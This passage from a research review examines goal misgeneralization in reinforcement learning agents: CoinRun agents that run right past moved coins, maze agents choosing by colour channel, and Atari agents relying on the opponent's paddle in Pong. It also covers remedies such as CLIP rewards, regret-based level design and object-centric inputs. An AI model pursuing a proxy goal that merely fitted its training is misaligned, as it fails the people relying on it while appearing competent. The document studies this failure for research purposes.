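| CLIP fine-tuned for both | 72% |

In all but the first variant, the agent also had to predict the total of the upcoming scores. Without that task, it did equally badly with the original and the fine-tuned CLIP, which suggests that it ignored the score because it had no reason to use it, much as InstructRL could ignore the sentence.

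One of the two fine-tuning objectives trains the score to reflect how many steps remain until the goal described in the text, so that it rises steadily instead of fluctuating. The other trains the encoders to infer the expert's action from two consecutive screens, which teaches them to ignore backgrounds and textures. Both adjust only small added layers and leave CLIP's own weights unchanged. They help because CLIP learned mostly from ordinary pictures, so its scores can be unreliable on cartoonish game screens.

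Fine-tuning could easily have backfired. The coin was at the far right in every recording, so a score that tracks progress could have come to measure distance travelled, which would have reintroduced the proxy goal. The result on moved coins suggests that this mostly did not happen. The encoders trained from scratch on the same recordings with the same two objectives, but without CLIP's knowledge, did about 10 points worse. CLIP's prior plausibly steered the fine-tuning towards the coin.

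But CLIP on its own, at 63%, was no better than the encoders trained from scratch. Every variant processed the screen through a second pretrained network, so the comparison includes no agent without pretrained knowledge. The scores are averages over only three runs.

The maze results are weaker than they look. The best agent reached 75% of the expert's success on its training mazes and 36% when the cheese moved. The variant with encoders trained from scratch reached only 19% on its training mazes but 33% when the cheese moved. Some of the moved cheese was presumably close enough to the start for even a poor navigator to find it. If so, most of the best agent's 36% is weak evidence about which goal it had.

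The agents' internal states also provide some evidence. Kim and colleagues compared the last ten steps of successful and failed runs on the same CoinRun level and measured how often these states matched. In InstructRL they matched 35% of the time, so that agent represented reaching the coin and missing it fairly similarly. With the fine-tuned CLIP score, they matched less than 6% of the time.

### When the model does not recognize the object

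The researchers did not test the agent with an object that CLIP could not recognize. In the closest test, they computed the score from an irrelevant sentence about the venue of a machine-learning conference. The agent performed worse on both the training and test levels, so a meaningless score can damage an agent's skill as well as its choice of goal.

With an unfamiliar coin, the agent would more likely run past it as competently as before. If the score stayed flat throughout training and testing, the agent could rely only on the recordings, which fit "go right" perfectly. This is a guess, but the variant that ignored the score, at 56%, gives an idea of how such an agent might do.

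Agents that have no recordings to imitate depend much more on the score. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used CLIP's score as the only reward for a simulated humanoid robot. Short descriptions such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" were enough for it to learn five of the eight poses they tried. Kneeling succeeded in 36% of attempts with the simulator's original graphics, in 91% after the researchers made the colours and textures more realistic, and in 100% after they also moved the camera. In a simpler task, driving a car to the top of a hill, the agent failed to learn until the researchers drew a realistic mountain.

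Crossed arms never worked, and hands on hips worked only 64% of the time. The researchers suspect that both poses look too much like ordinary standing for CLIP to tell the difference. Kneeling succeeded every time with the largest of four CLIP models and never with the other three, so larger models may well remove these particular failures. But Rocamonde and colleagues expect that a short description may still leave out part of what the person wanted.

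*Vision-Language Models Provide Promptable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Mees and colleagues, 2024) offers a cleaner comparison of familiar and unfamiliar things, though with a different model, InstructBLIP. The researchers asked the model questions about Minecraft screens, such as whether there was a cow in the picture, and gave its internal encoding of the question and answer to a learning agent. This agent succeeded at milking cows 223 times, compared with 95 for an agent that received only the model's image features. Both agents had 52 successes at fighting endermen, creatures that exist only in Minecraft. With pigmen, which are also unique to the game, the encoding helped by about a quarter. The researchers hypothesize that the model represents such creatures poorly because it learned from natural images.

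The Minecraft agents still received the game's true reward, so the model's poor recognition slowed their learning without giving them a wrong goal. People can sometimes improve recognition with a one-sentence hint. Telling the model that Minecraft spiders are black helped it detect them, but similar hints about cows and sheep made it worse at detecting those animals.

The same score can also be accurate enough to identify a target but too coarse to guide an agent to it. In a simulated robot task, Kim and colleagues asked an arm to lift a cup from a part of the table where it had never appeared in the recordings. Adding the unchanged CLIP score did not improve on an agent without it, while fine-tuning CLIP raised success from 20% to 51%. They attribute the lack of improvement to the finer control the task needs, not to a failure to recognize cups.

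### Moving a few coins

Langosco and colleagues found a much simpler remedy for their own agent. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably, and randomizing its position in more levels helped further. This method needs no captions or second model, but someone has to think of moving the coin.

The required share varies from game to game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid-world games and found that agents needed the proxy and the true goal to differ in about 10% of training levels in two of them and about 1% in the third. In a version of the cheese maze, an agent trained with fewer such levels still went to the corner.

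Shah and colleagues varied the range of coin positions instead of the share of levels. Training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The maze agent saw cheese away from the exact corner in most of its training mazes, far more than 2%, but still learned the wrong thing. The difference is probably that an agent following the combined rule, running right and taking any coin it comes near, finds most coins because it crosses the whole level anyway, while a mouse on its way to the corner may never pass the cheese. If this is right, the extra levels need to rule out the rules that would fail later, and a few very different levels can do that better than many slightly different ones.

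### Letting an adversary choose the levels

Designers can also automate the search for informative levels. The regret of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$ is the return it misses there compared with the best possible policy:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mixture of levels. In minimax regret training, an adversary chooses the mixture that maximizes the agent's regret, and the agent is trained to keep that maximum small. If the coin rarely moves, ignoring it barely lowers the agent's average return. But an adversary can fill the mixture with levels where the coin has moved, and in those levels the agent can lose the whole reward.

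Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return after deployment, whatever mixture of the available levels it meets. If the agent can see which level it is in, a single policy can play every level optimally, so the best achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that loses at most $\varepsilon$ on any level, and so at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture. When the agent sees only part of the level, the bound is slightly weaker.

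The guarantee covers only levels the simulator can produce, and it assumes the reward is correct in all of them. Designers don't have to know that the coin's position matters, but they have to build a game in which the coin can move.

Real adversaries also fall short of the ideal one. The simpler method in the experiments stores and replays levels with high estimated regret. A more advanced one also makes random edits to stored levels. In the cheese maze, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be informative, while all the regret-based methods worked with 1%. The best combination worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was informative, but it relied on a program that calculated the highest possible score for each level, and such programs rarely exist outside toy games.

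Without it, the adversary has to estimate the best possible score from the best one the agent has achieved so far. In a game with keys and chests, the agent rarely scored well by chance on the informative levels, so the adversary underestimated the agent's regret there. The advanced adversary then did worse than ordinary training. If training starts with no informative levels, the adversary has none to replay and can succeed only if its edits can create them.

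### Two guesses and one bit of advice

Armstrong's team proposed a remedy that uses the new levels but no reward from them. Their algorithm, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), is proprietary to Aligned AI, the company that reported the results, so other researchers can't check how it works from the report.

The agent first learned on the usual levels, with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, heading mainly right, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two guesses about what the reward was for, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A person looked at one typical image for each guess and chose the coin guess. The agent then practised for 100,000 steps with that guess as its reward.

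On 50,000 new levels, it got the coin 71.7% of the time, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. A version that pursued the average of both guesses, without the person's choice, got 65.4%. The agent that used the person's choice still missed more than a quarter of the coins, though Armstrong and colleagues present this as solving the CoinRun problem. They don't report how an agent trained on moved coins scores on the same test, so it is unclear how many of the misses were avoidable.

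ACE also relies on a human prior when a person picks the coin. That person had no more reward information than the agent did, and chose from knowing what coins in games are for. This takes little effort, because the person only has to choose between two pictures and doesn't have to foresee the ambiguity. Shah's team discuss a related approach, in which an agent keeps many functions that fit its training and defers to a person where their outputs differ. The agent can become too cautious if it waits for all the outputs to match.

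### When a prior is worth more than extra data

In CoinRun, CLIP's prior modestly favoured the intended goal. The best version scored 72%. If an agent that ignores the coin scores roughly 56% and the expert's 100% is the ceiling, that closed a little over a third of the gap. A designer who already suspects that the coin's position matters should simply move the coin in some training levels.

The prior fails where the pictures look unlike CLIP's training images, where the right and wrong outcomes look alike, and where the instruction omits something the designer cares about. People can foresee some of these errors by looking at the scores before an agent acts on them. Rocamonde's team plotted the score against the car's position and could see that it gave poor guidance with the plain graphics. The effect of model size would have been harder to predict, because the score's agreement with human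 judgements improved smoothly as the models grew, while success at kneeling jumped from 0% to 100% between the two largest.

Whether the prior or extra data works better depends on how likely designers are to foresee which feature will change. As a crude estimate, suppose that varying the right feature in training closes the whole gap, varying any other feature closes none of it, and the prior closes 37% whichever feature changes. The prior is then the better choice if designers have less than a 37% chance of thinking of the right feature. The 37% figure comes from one game whose instruction names the coin. Designers can also use both remedies.

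For tasks outside games, the chance may be low. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned, before the COVID-19 pandemic, to schedule a woman's meetings with her friends. She had always met them in restaurants, so "book a restaurant" and "arrange what she prefers" both fitted every training example. The two goals diverged when the pandemic led her to prefer video calls. No designer would have put a pandemic into 2% of the training data, and the adversary could have found one only if somebody had built a simulator that included pandemics. An instruction to arrange what she prefers separates the two goals, and whoever writes it doesn't need to know what will change her preference.

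## Colour or shape: which feature of the goal an agent carries over

An agent rewarded for reaching one particular object never learns whether the object's colour or its shape counted. A designer can separate a coin from the end of a level by moving the coin, but can't separate an object's colour from its shape that way. To find out which feature the agent relied on, someone has to show it new objects that have only one of the two.

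### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent carries over the colour or the shape of its goal in a second version of their mouse maze. In training, the agent got a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line, which appeared at a random place in each maze. The test mazes instead had a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, also at random places, so position favoured neither. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but otherwise it usually went to the gem. It did so 89% of the time (n = 102), leaving out the cases where it had to pass through the red line to get there.

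The agent seems to have carried over the goal's colour rather than its shape. Many people would expect the opposite, partly because children tend to extend new words to objects of the same shape.

### How children extend a new word

In the standard experiment, an adult shows a child an unfamiliar object, gives it a made-up name and asks which of several other objects has the same name. Children tend to choose an object of the same shape over one of the same colour, texture or size, according to the summary of findings in *Competition Between Object Topology and Surface Features*. Landau and colleagues, whose early experiments drew attention to this shape bias, took it as a sign that very young children already have expectations about the kinds of things nouns refer to. Psychologists still disagree about its source. Some think it is driven by what the child sees, while others think early concepts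 influence it, according to *How children generalize novel nouns*.

Children's shape bias mostly concerns words. *Seeing the Forest but Naming the Trees* notes that young children do not show the same preference for shape when an adult asks for "one that matches" without naming the object. The task also requires little visual analysis, because the objects have very simple shapes and the correct choice is an exact match. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* argues that children therefore mainly need to know that shape matters for names.

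Experience can change the bias too. Two-year-olds typically extend a name to new objects by shape, but adults go by what the object is for. In *Beyond the Shape of Things*, Zuniga-Montanez, Kita and colleagues (2021) spent seven weeks naming objects for twelve 17-month-olds and demonstrating what the objects did. These infants came to extend names by function, while twelve others, who saw the same objects without names or demonstrations, did not. The groups were small, but the result suggests that function isn't too hard a concept for infants. According to research reviewed in *Relation between dimensional distinctiveness and comparison format*, children can even learn to go by texture if they compare several examples that share it.

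The maze agent was given no words, so its situation was closer to that of a child who has to find a match. A preference for colour would therefore not by itself make it unlike a person. Someone told to "find the line" would presumably go to the red line, but the instruction would have determined that choice.

### One colour channel out of three

It is also doubtful that the agent preferred colour in any ordinary sense. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the original test made the line harder to see than the gem. The game shrinks each image of the maze from 512 pixels a side to 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the line completely in about half of them and the gem in only about 20%. The agent may therefore have gone to the gem in many trials because it could not see the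 line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version with small mazes, no dead ends, and clearly visible objects in pure colours. An agent could learn it in about 40 minutes of computing time instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000. In most of their experiments, they trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and, here, its training levels. They then tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels.

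The researchers measured skill separately from preference. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object and an agent moving at random took 96, so an agent that still needed only a few steps had kept its skill, whichever object it chose. Even an agent with a clear goal stepped on the other object about 20% of the time because it was in the way, so they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

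When the choice was between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment, but several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, though others still went to the gem. All the agents were trained with the same procedure and reward, so only the random seed could explain why their preferences differed.

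The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose depends on how a computer stores colour. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, with no blue. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by checking only the red grid, or only the green one, and nothing in training favours either. On a black background, this is what the two kinds of agent can detect in a test:

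| Objects in the test | Agent that relies on red | Agent that relies on green |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Both | Only the gem |
| Green line and yellow gem | Only the gem | Both |
| Red line and green line | Only the red line | Only the green line |

An agent that relies on green can't detect the red line, so it goes to the yellow gem, and an observer concludes that it cares about colour. If the same agent then prefers a green line to the gem, the observer concludes that it cares about shape. With textured backgrounds, most agents probably relied on green because the colours of the textures were spread unevenly over the three grids. When the researchers made the backgrounds black, the results for red and green lines became much more alike.

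The researchers also tested this explanation with a regression. If it is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because both choices come from relying on green. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), which is a fairly strong relationship but weaker than they expected.

Tracking a single colour channel does not explain how every agent behaved. One preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents on a pure red line, which appears in only one channel and so leaves no choice of which channel to track. These agents should all have generalized the same way, but when they had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly, and the researchers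 do not know why.

Shape could also matter even if the channel explanation is right. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so if an agent that relies on that channel reliably chooses the line, something other than brightness must explain the choice, and shape is the obvious candidate. Arbitrary channel choice seems to explain much of the apparent preference for colour, but at least some agents also seem to learn something about shape.

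Storing colour differently might have produced a different apparent bias. Suppose the game had described each pixel by hue, saturation and brightness. Pure red, green and yellow differ in hue but have the same saturation and brightness. An agent that found the line through saturation would then have detected the red line as easily as the yellow gem, and could have told them apart only by shape. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, but it shows how the effect of an engineer's choice, made for convenience, could be mistaken for a trait of the agent. The people who played the altered video games expected things that look alike to behave alike. An agent that also treats similar-looking things alike can still generalize differently from them, because which things look alike depends on the encoding.

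### Texture, shape and shrunken pictures

Researchers have also debated whether image classifiers rely on shape or texture. Geirhos and colleagues introduced a test with pictures that combine the outline of one thing with the surface of another, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. The usual score is the percentage of shape answers among those that match either shape or texture. People score about 95%. ResNet-50, for years a standard image classifier, chose the texture on 70–80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025).

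The test has since turned out to be a poor measure. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of its pictures are hard to recognize, even for people. The score also doesn't show how often a model recognizes either the shape or the texture. A model that gets the shape right on 8% of pictures and the texture on 2% scores 80%, and so does one that gets 80% and 20%. *Visual Anagrams* found that removing texture from the background, without changing the object, raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as special training against texture did.

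Kim, Lee and colleagues made a new set of pictures that show shape or texture separately, and checked with 88 people that both were recognizable. They measured how high a model ranks the correct answer among all the labels it knows. On a scale where 0.5 is neutral, ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one. Its well-known texture bias may have come largely from the old test's pictures. Among ResNet-50 models trained in different ways, the more accurate ones made more use of both shape and texture, so weakening the response to texture is not obviously an improvement.

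Current models vary in whether they favour shape or texture. On the new test, OpenCLIP (an open version of the CLIP model that guided the coin agent) and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, both favour shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still finds that standard vision encoders strongly favour texture on pictures with conflicting cues, but that they shift markedly towards shape when language guides the training. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that models which learn to generate images lean towards shape more than traditional classifiers do, but that the result varies a lot between kinds of object. Training with language or on generation seems to push models towards shape, though both 2026 results come from the older style of test.

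Imagen, an image generator that researchers also used as a classifier, reached a shape bias of 0.99, one of the most human-looking scores. This can be explained by its small input size, though some of those researchers thought that learning to generate pictures had made its vision more human. Imagen shrinks its input to 64 pixels a side, which removes fine texture and leaves the outlines. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred or shrank the pictures for an OpenCLIP model that normally scored 0.60. Without any retraining, its shape bias rose steadily with the amount of blur, enough to account for Imagen's advantage.

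The maze game also shrinks its images to 64 pixels a side, which made the line vanish. Whether shrinking makes a system look more human depends on how large the important shapes are. In Imagen's case, though, the effect is only partly an artefact. The human eye and the early stages of visual processing also filter out fine detail, especially when a picture appears for only a fifth of a second, as it did for the people in these tests. The blur that best matched people's errors was close to the blur the human visual system produces when a picture is shown that briefly. People's shape bias may therefore come partly from how their visual system encodes images.

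### Letting a network's eyesight mature

If some of the human bias comes from how vision develops, a network might acquire it by going through the same stages. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) combined decades of measurements of children's eyesight into a training schedule. The network first trains on blurred pictures with weak colours and only the strongest contrasts. The pictures gradually become clearer over a period corresponding to the first 25 years of life.

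The researchers trained ResNet-50 on 1.5 million photographs in this way, using different settings. Without the schedule, it had a shape bias of 0.34 and recognized 63.0% of test pictures. One setting raised the shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. Another reached 0.83 but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy, and the most extreme reached 0.90, within the human range. In experiments that varied one factor at a time, contrast mattered much more than blur. Presenting the same degraded pictures in random order gave a weaker shape bias, so the order also contributed.

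These scores come from the old test, which has the problems already described, but Lu and colleagues also used pictures in which the parts of a scene together form a hidden shape. Their most shape-biased network identified 36% of the shapes, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 15% for GPT-4o and 12% for Llama 4 Scout. A small network with the right training could therefore beat much larger ones at this task. Newer models have since replaced all three of the larger ones, so the comparison doesn't show how well the best vision-language models do now.

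### Fitting a model to human judgments of similarity

A more direct approach is to ask people which things are alike and train a model to match their answers. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) did this with an odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one that doesn't belong. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), which announced the study's publication in *Nature*, gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on things like background and texture.

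The method has three stages. The first makes a "teacher" out of SigLIP, a large model trained on images and their captions. SigLIP turns picture $i$ into a vector $x_i$. The researchers leave SigLIP itself unchanged and learn a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ that rearrange its output. The similarity of two pictures, and the probability that $i$ and $j$ are the pair that belongs together in a group of three, are then

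$$S_{ij}=(Wx_i+b)^\top(Wx_j+b),\qquad q_{ij}=\frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}.$$

In an invented example, if the similarity is 2 for fox and cat, 1 for fox and starfish, and 0 for cat and starfish, the teacher picks the starfish as the odd one out with a probability of about 67%. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ until such probabilities match those estimated from human choices, including how unsure people are. A penalty keeps $W$ close to a simple rescaling, so that pictures that were near neighbours in SigLIP remain so.

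The human judgments cover only 1,854 pictures, too few to retrain a whole model, so in the second stage the researchers use the teacher's judgments instead. They pass ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, through the teacher and sort the results into clusters. They then repeatedly draw two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and record the teacher's probabilities for each group of three. In the third stage, they train other vision models, the "students", to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

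The students' similarity judgments became much more like people's. On judgments about broadly different things, the original models agreed with the majority of people roughly 35–57% of the time and the students 66–69%. Individual people agreed with the majority 62% of the time. Before this training, one model placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards it placed them near other animals.

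The students also learned better from few examples. The researchers gave four models one labelled picture of each category in ten collections of images, and accuracy improved in 32 of the 40 combinations of model and collection. To test distribution shift, they trained a classifier on some members of a category and tested it on others, for instance training it to recognise dogs from Dalmatians and testing it on poodles. Every model improved on all four of these tests. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs that fool classifiers but not people.

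Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a teacher that had not been trained on human judgments. Its students still gained most of the one-shot improvement, so much of the benefit came from copying a strong model. Human judgments added a small but fairly consistent amount, improving the result in 80 of 110 combinations of model and data. The evidence that they helped with distribution shift is more indirect. Even the model that had served as the teacher improved when the researchers trained it on the new data, which it could hardly have done just by copying itself.

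The tests also favour a human-like prior. People decided that poodles and Dalmatians are both dogs, so a model that groups things as people do starts with an advantage. A test in which the useful grouping did not follow human categories might well give the opposite result.

### When closeness to people makes a model worse

Training on human judgments can also make models worse. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained models directly on the original judgments, without the teacher model, one-shot accuracy on ImageNet almost always fell. Even the full method had mixed results on corrupted pictures and artistic renditions, and the SigLIP students got slightly worse on them. The researchers doubt that perfect agreement with people is always desirable, since human judgments contain errors and contradictions.

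In *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of training models on human judgments depends on the kind of judgment. They trained models on people's choices between pictures with roughly the same content but different poses, layouts, colours or numbers of objects. The models got better at counting objects in 35 of 36 comparisons, but mostly got worse at classifying ordinary photographs. Training on the odd-one-out judgments that Muttenthaler's team started from made counting worse. A little training worked better than a lot for finding the same item of clothing in another picture.

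Better classifiers don't automatically become more human-like, either. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025), larger models, longer training and stronger data augmentation (randomly altering the training pictures) all tended to raise accuracy but lower agreement with human perception. However, the study measured agreement about image distortions, which is very different from knowing that a lizard is an animal.

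Almost all of this evidence on human-like vision concerns recognition rather than the choice of what to pursue, and none of these researchers gave their improved vision to an agent in the maze. A representation that puts the red line closer to the yellow line than to the gem would probably make it easier to learn "go to lines". But the agent would still have to learn to act on that similarity, and it might not, since the mouse could locate the cheese but often went to the corner.

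### Was the line ever the goal?

If a human-like shape bias led the maze agent to the red line, that would be an improvement only if the designer wanted lines. Every object rewarded in training was both yellow and a line, so the reward fitted "collect yellow things" as well as "collect lines". Langosco and colleagues acknowledge this, and call the original agent's choice of colour over shape goal misgeneralization only if the agent "is meant to collect lines and not gems".

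Shape is clearly the better guide in some cases and colour in others. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask whether a self-driving car might behave differently in an area where the school buses are red instead of yellow. It shouldn't, because a red school bus still carries children. But the same car has to tell a red traffic light from a green one, and shape doesn't help with that. A fixed bias towards either feature would therefore fail in one of these cases, and the car might still drive very competently as it made the mistake. People manage both because they don't apply the shape bias everywhere. They take account of what a thing is for, what someone has called it and which examples they have seen. Training a network to favour outlines doesn't teach it to use any of this information.

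Errors that come from a shape bias would be fairly easy for people to imagine, whereas hardly anyone would look at the mouse and guess that it was ignoring the red part of the image. There is some evidence that similarity to people makes models easier to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that people could more easily interpret vision models that agreed more with their broad similarity judgments, although agreement about where to look in a picture made no significant difference. However, being able to interpret a vision model doesn't necessarily mean being able to predict what an agent will do with it.

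The random seed also makes prediction harder. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on a white line, and only one kept its skill and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one in 500 runs produces such an agent, a designer who trains and tests 20 agents has about a 4% chance of seeing one. Testing other agents trained the same way is therefore a poor substitute for testing the agent that will be used.

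For this maze, the designer could add some red lines and yellow gems to the training levels and reward the agent for the right ones, but would first have to decide which ones are right. A person in the maze who had only the original reward as a guide would also have to guess.

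## Atari agents that are given objects instead of pixels

In the Atari game *Pong*, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and each side scores by getting the ball past the other. Reinforcement learning agents learn to play it very well from the pixels on the screen. Maps of the parts of the screen that influence their choices highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. But when Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues made the opponent's paddle invisible but left it playing, the agents did no better than random play (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024).

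The agents had been using the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball was. The opponent is programmed to follow the ball's height with a small delay, so the two heights have a correlation above 99%, and an agent can place its own paddle by watching either. The researchers suggest that the opponent was the more dependable cue because the ball flickers on screen. In a later test, *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) left the opponent visible but made it stand still after returning the ball. An agent that had won by 16 points on average now lost by about 13.

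Agents given a list of objects instead of pixels learned the same shortcut, so an object prior doesn't guarantee that an agent will attend to the right object.

### Making the games easier

Extra difficulty can't explain the agent's losses in *Pong*, because an opponent that stands still is easier to beat. The agent must have depended on something that the change took away. When a change makes a game harder, the difficulty may explain a lower score, since people would score less too.

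The source code of Atari games is not public, so the researchers alter a game by overwriting its memory while it runs. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. *Pong* stores the opponent's position in two cells, and changing one of them has no effect because the program overwrites it at the next step. To make the opponent stand still, the researchers write its old position into the other cell whenever the ball is heading for the agent, which they detect by comparing the ball's position at successive steps.

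Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended the collection to more than 224 variations of over 33 games. They tested six algorithms. Four of them, DQN and its relatives C51, M-DQN and i-DQN, learn to estimate how much reward each action will bring. The other two, PPO and IMPALA, adjust the probabilities of actions directly, and IMPALA also uses a more complex network. Every agent trained only on the original game and then played its variations.

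For comparison, the researchers recruited people online. They kept the data of 128 of the 160 who finished, leaving out those who had clearly stopped playing or had technical trouble. (One passage puts the number at 134, but the account of the exclusions supports 128.) Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. These are the scores before and after the change in seven of the games:

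| Game | Change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway* | Cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| *Kangaroo* | Monkeys and falling coconuts removed | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| *Frostbite* | Ice floes lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| *Boxing* | Player's boxer coloured red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| *Pong* | Opponent stands still after returning the ball | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
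| *Space Invaders* | Shields moved by three pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | Different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

To compare games with different scoring, the researchers subtract what random play earns. If $M$ is a player's score and $R$ the random score, the performance change is

$$PC=\frac{(M_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{new}})-(M_{\text{old}}-R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}}-R_{\text{old}}|}.$$

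Random play scores −20.6 in both versions of *Pong*, so PPO's margin over random play fell by 85%, from 38.6 points to 5.6.

People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, fell slightly on *Bank Heist* and fell by about a third on *Ms. Pac-Man*. The researchers suspect that people playing *Ms. Pac-Man* were tired or had memorized a safe route through the old maze. IMPALA handled the variations best of the pixel-based agents, and its typical score on them was still above that of professional game testers on the original games. But it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, and the other algorithms did worse.

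The comparison with people is not quite even. The participants first read a description of the game's objective and, judging by a sample page of the instructions, those playing *Freeway* were also told that the cars would be stopped. They always played the altered game last, when they had the most practice, and they could keep learning during the last 15 minutes, whereas the agents' networks no longer changed. Some of their gains also come from the scoring, since even random play earned about nine times as many points in the altered version of *Asterix* as in the original. The paper's title refers to changes in scores rather than their levels, and in the altered *Pong*, PPO's −15 is not far below people's −12. None of this explains why an agent that could cross moving traffic usually failed to cross a road where the cars had stopped.

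### What an object list removes and what it leaves

Blüml and colleagues gave the same tests to several object-centric agents, all trained with PPO. Some saw a picture in which a program had blanked out the background and marked the objects. One received a list of numbers giving each object's type, position and size. Another, SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), also received a list of objects but chose its actions with a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

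Colour changes had very little effect on these agents, but most changes to the rules still caused large drops. SCoBots did best, losing less than 30% of its score on 9 of the 15 games, though it started from lower scores on some of them. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks down a brick wall with a ball, it scored 21 before and after the researchers recoloured the paddle and ball. The same change cut the score of PPO on pixels from 391 to 4.

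Giving an agent a list of objects instead of pixels removes shortcuts that depend on how things look, but not those that depend on how objects relate to each other. If the list leaves out colour, a red boxer and a white one produce the same input, so the agent chooses the same action. In Pong, however, the list still includes the position of the opponent's paddle as well as the ball's. A rule that follows the paddle earns nearly the same reward in training as a rule that follows the ball, whether the input is a picture or a list.

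Generalization also depends on how much information the input contains about each object. In the game *Amidar*, the player must visit every part of a grid while avoiding enemies. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025), replacing those enemies with pigs barely affected an agent that saw every object as the same kind of blank shape. The score of an agent that saw each type of object on a separate layer fell from 526 to 108, probably because the pigs appeared on a layer that had been empty throughout training. Labeling objects by type helps an agent treat different things differently, but it can also make the agent depend on categories that don't matter.

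In *Pong*, two of the agents that saw marked objects in a picture scored 12 even when the opponent stood still, compared with 18 or 19 in the normal game. So an agent with object inputs can avoid most of the drop in score that this shortcut causes, but SCoBots shows that it doesn't always.

### Taking the opponent off the list

Delfosse and colleagues discovered the *Pong* shortcut because they could read it in SCoBots, an agent that works in three stages. The first stage lists the objects and their properties. The second uses hand-written functions to compute relations between the objects, such as distances and speeds. The third chooses an action. For this stage, the researchers train a small neural network and then convert it into a decision tree.

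In *Pong*, the tree compared the heights of the agent's and the opponent's paddles and largely ignored the ball. When the researchers hid the opponent, SCoBots fell to the level of random play, just as the pixel-based agents had. The researchers then deleted the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent, which could then play both the normal game and the one with the invisible opponent. It no longer received the opponent's position, but it could still score by returning the ball at steep angles that made it hard for the opponent to reach.

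The object format made this repair easy, but a person had to notice the comparison between the paddles, realize that *Pong* is about the ball and judge that the agent could do without the opponent's position. A person also supplied the missing knowledge in the experiment with Aligned AI's algorithm, by picking the coin from two pictures. A bias that avoided the shortcut without such help would have led the agent to prefer the ball from the start. Deleting an object works only when the agent doesn't need it, and in *Boxing* the agent has to see its opponent.

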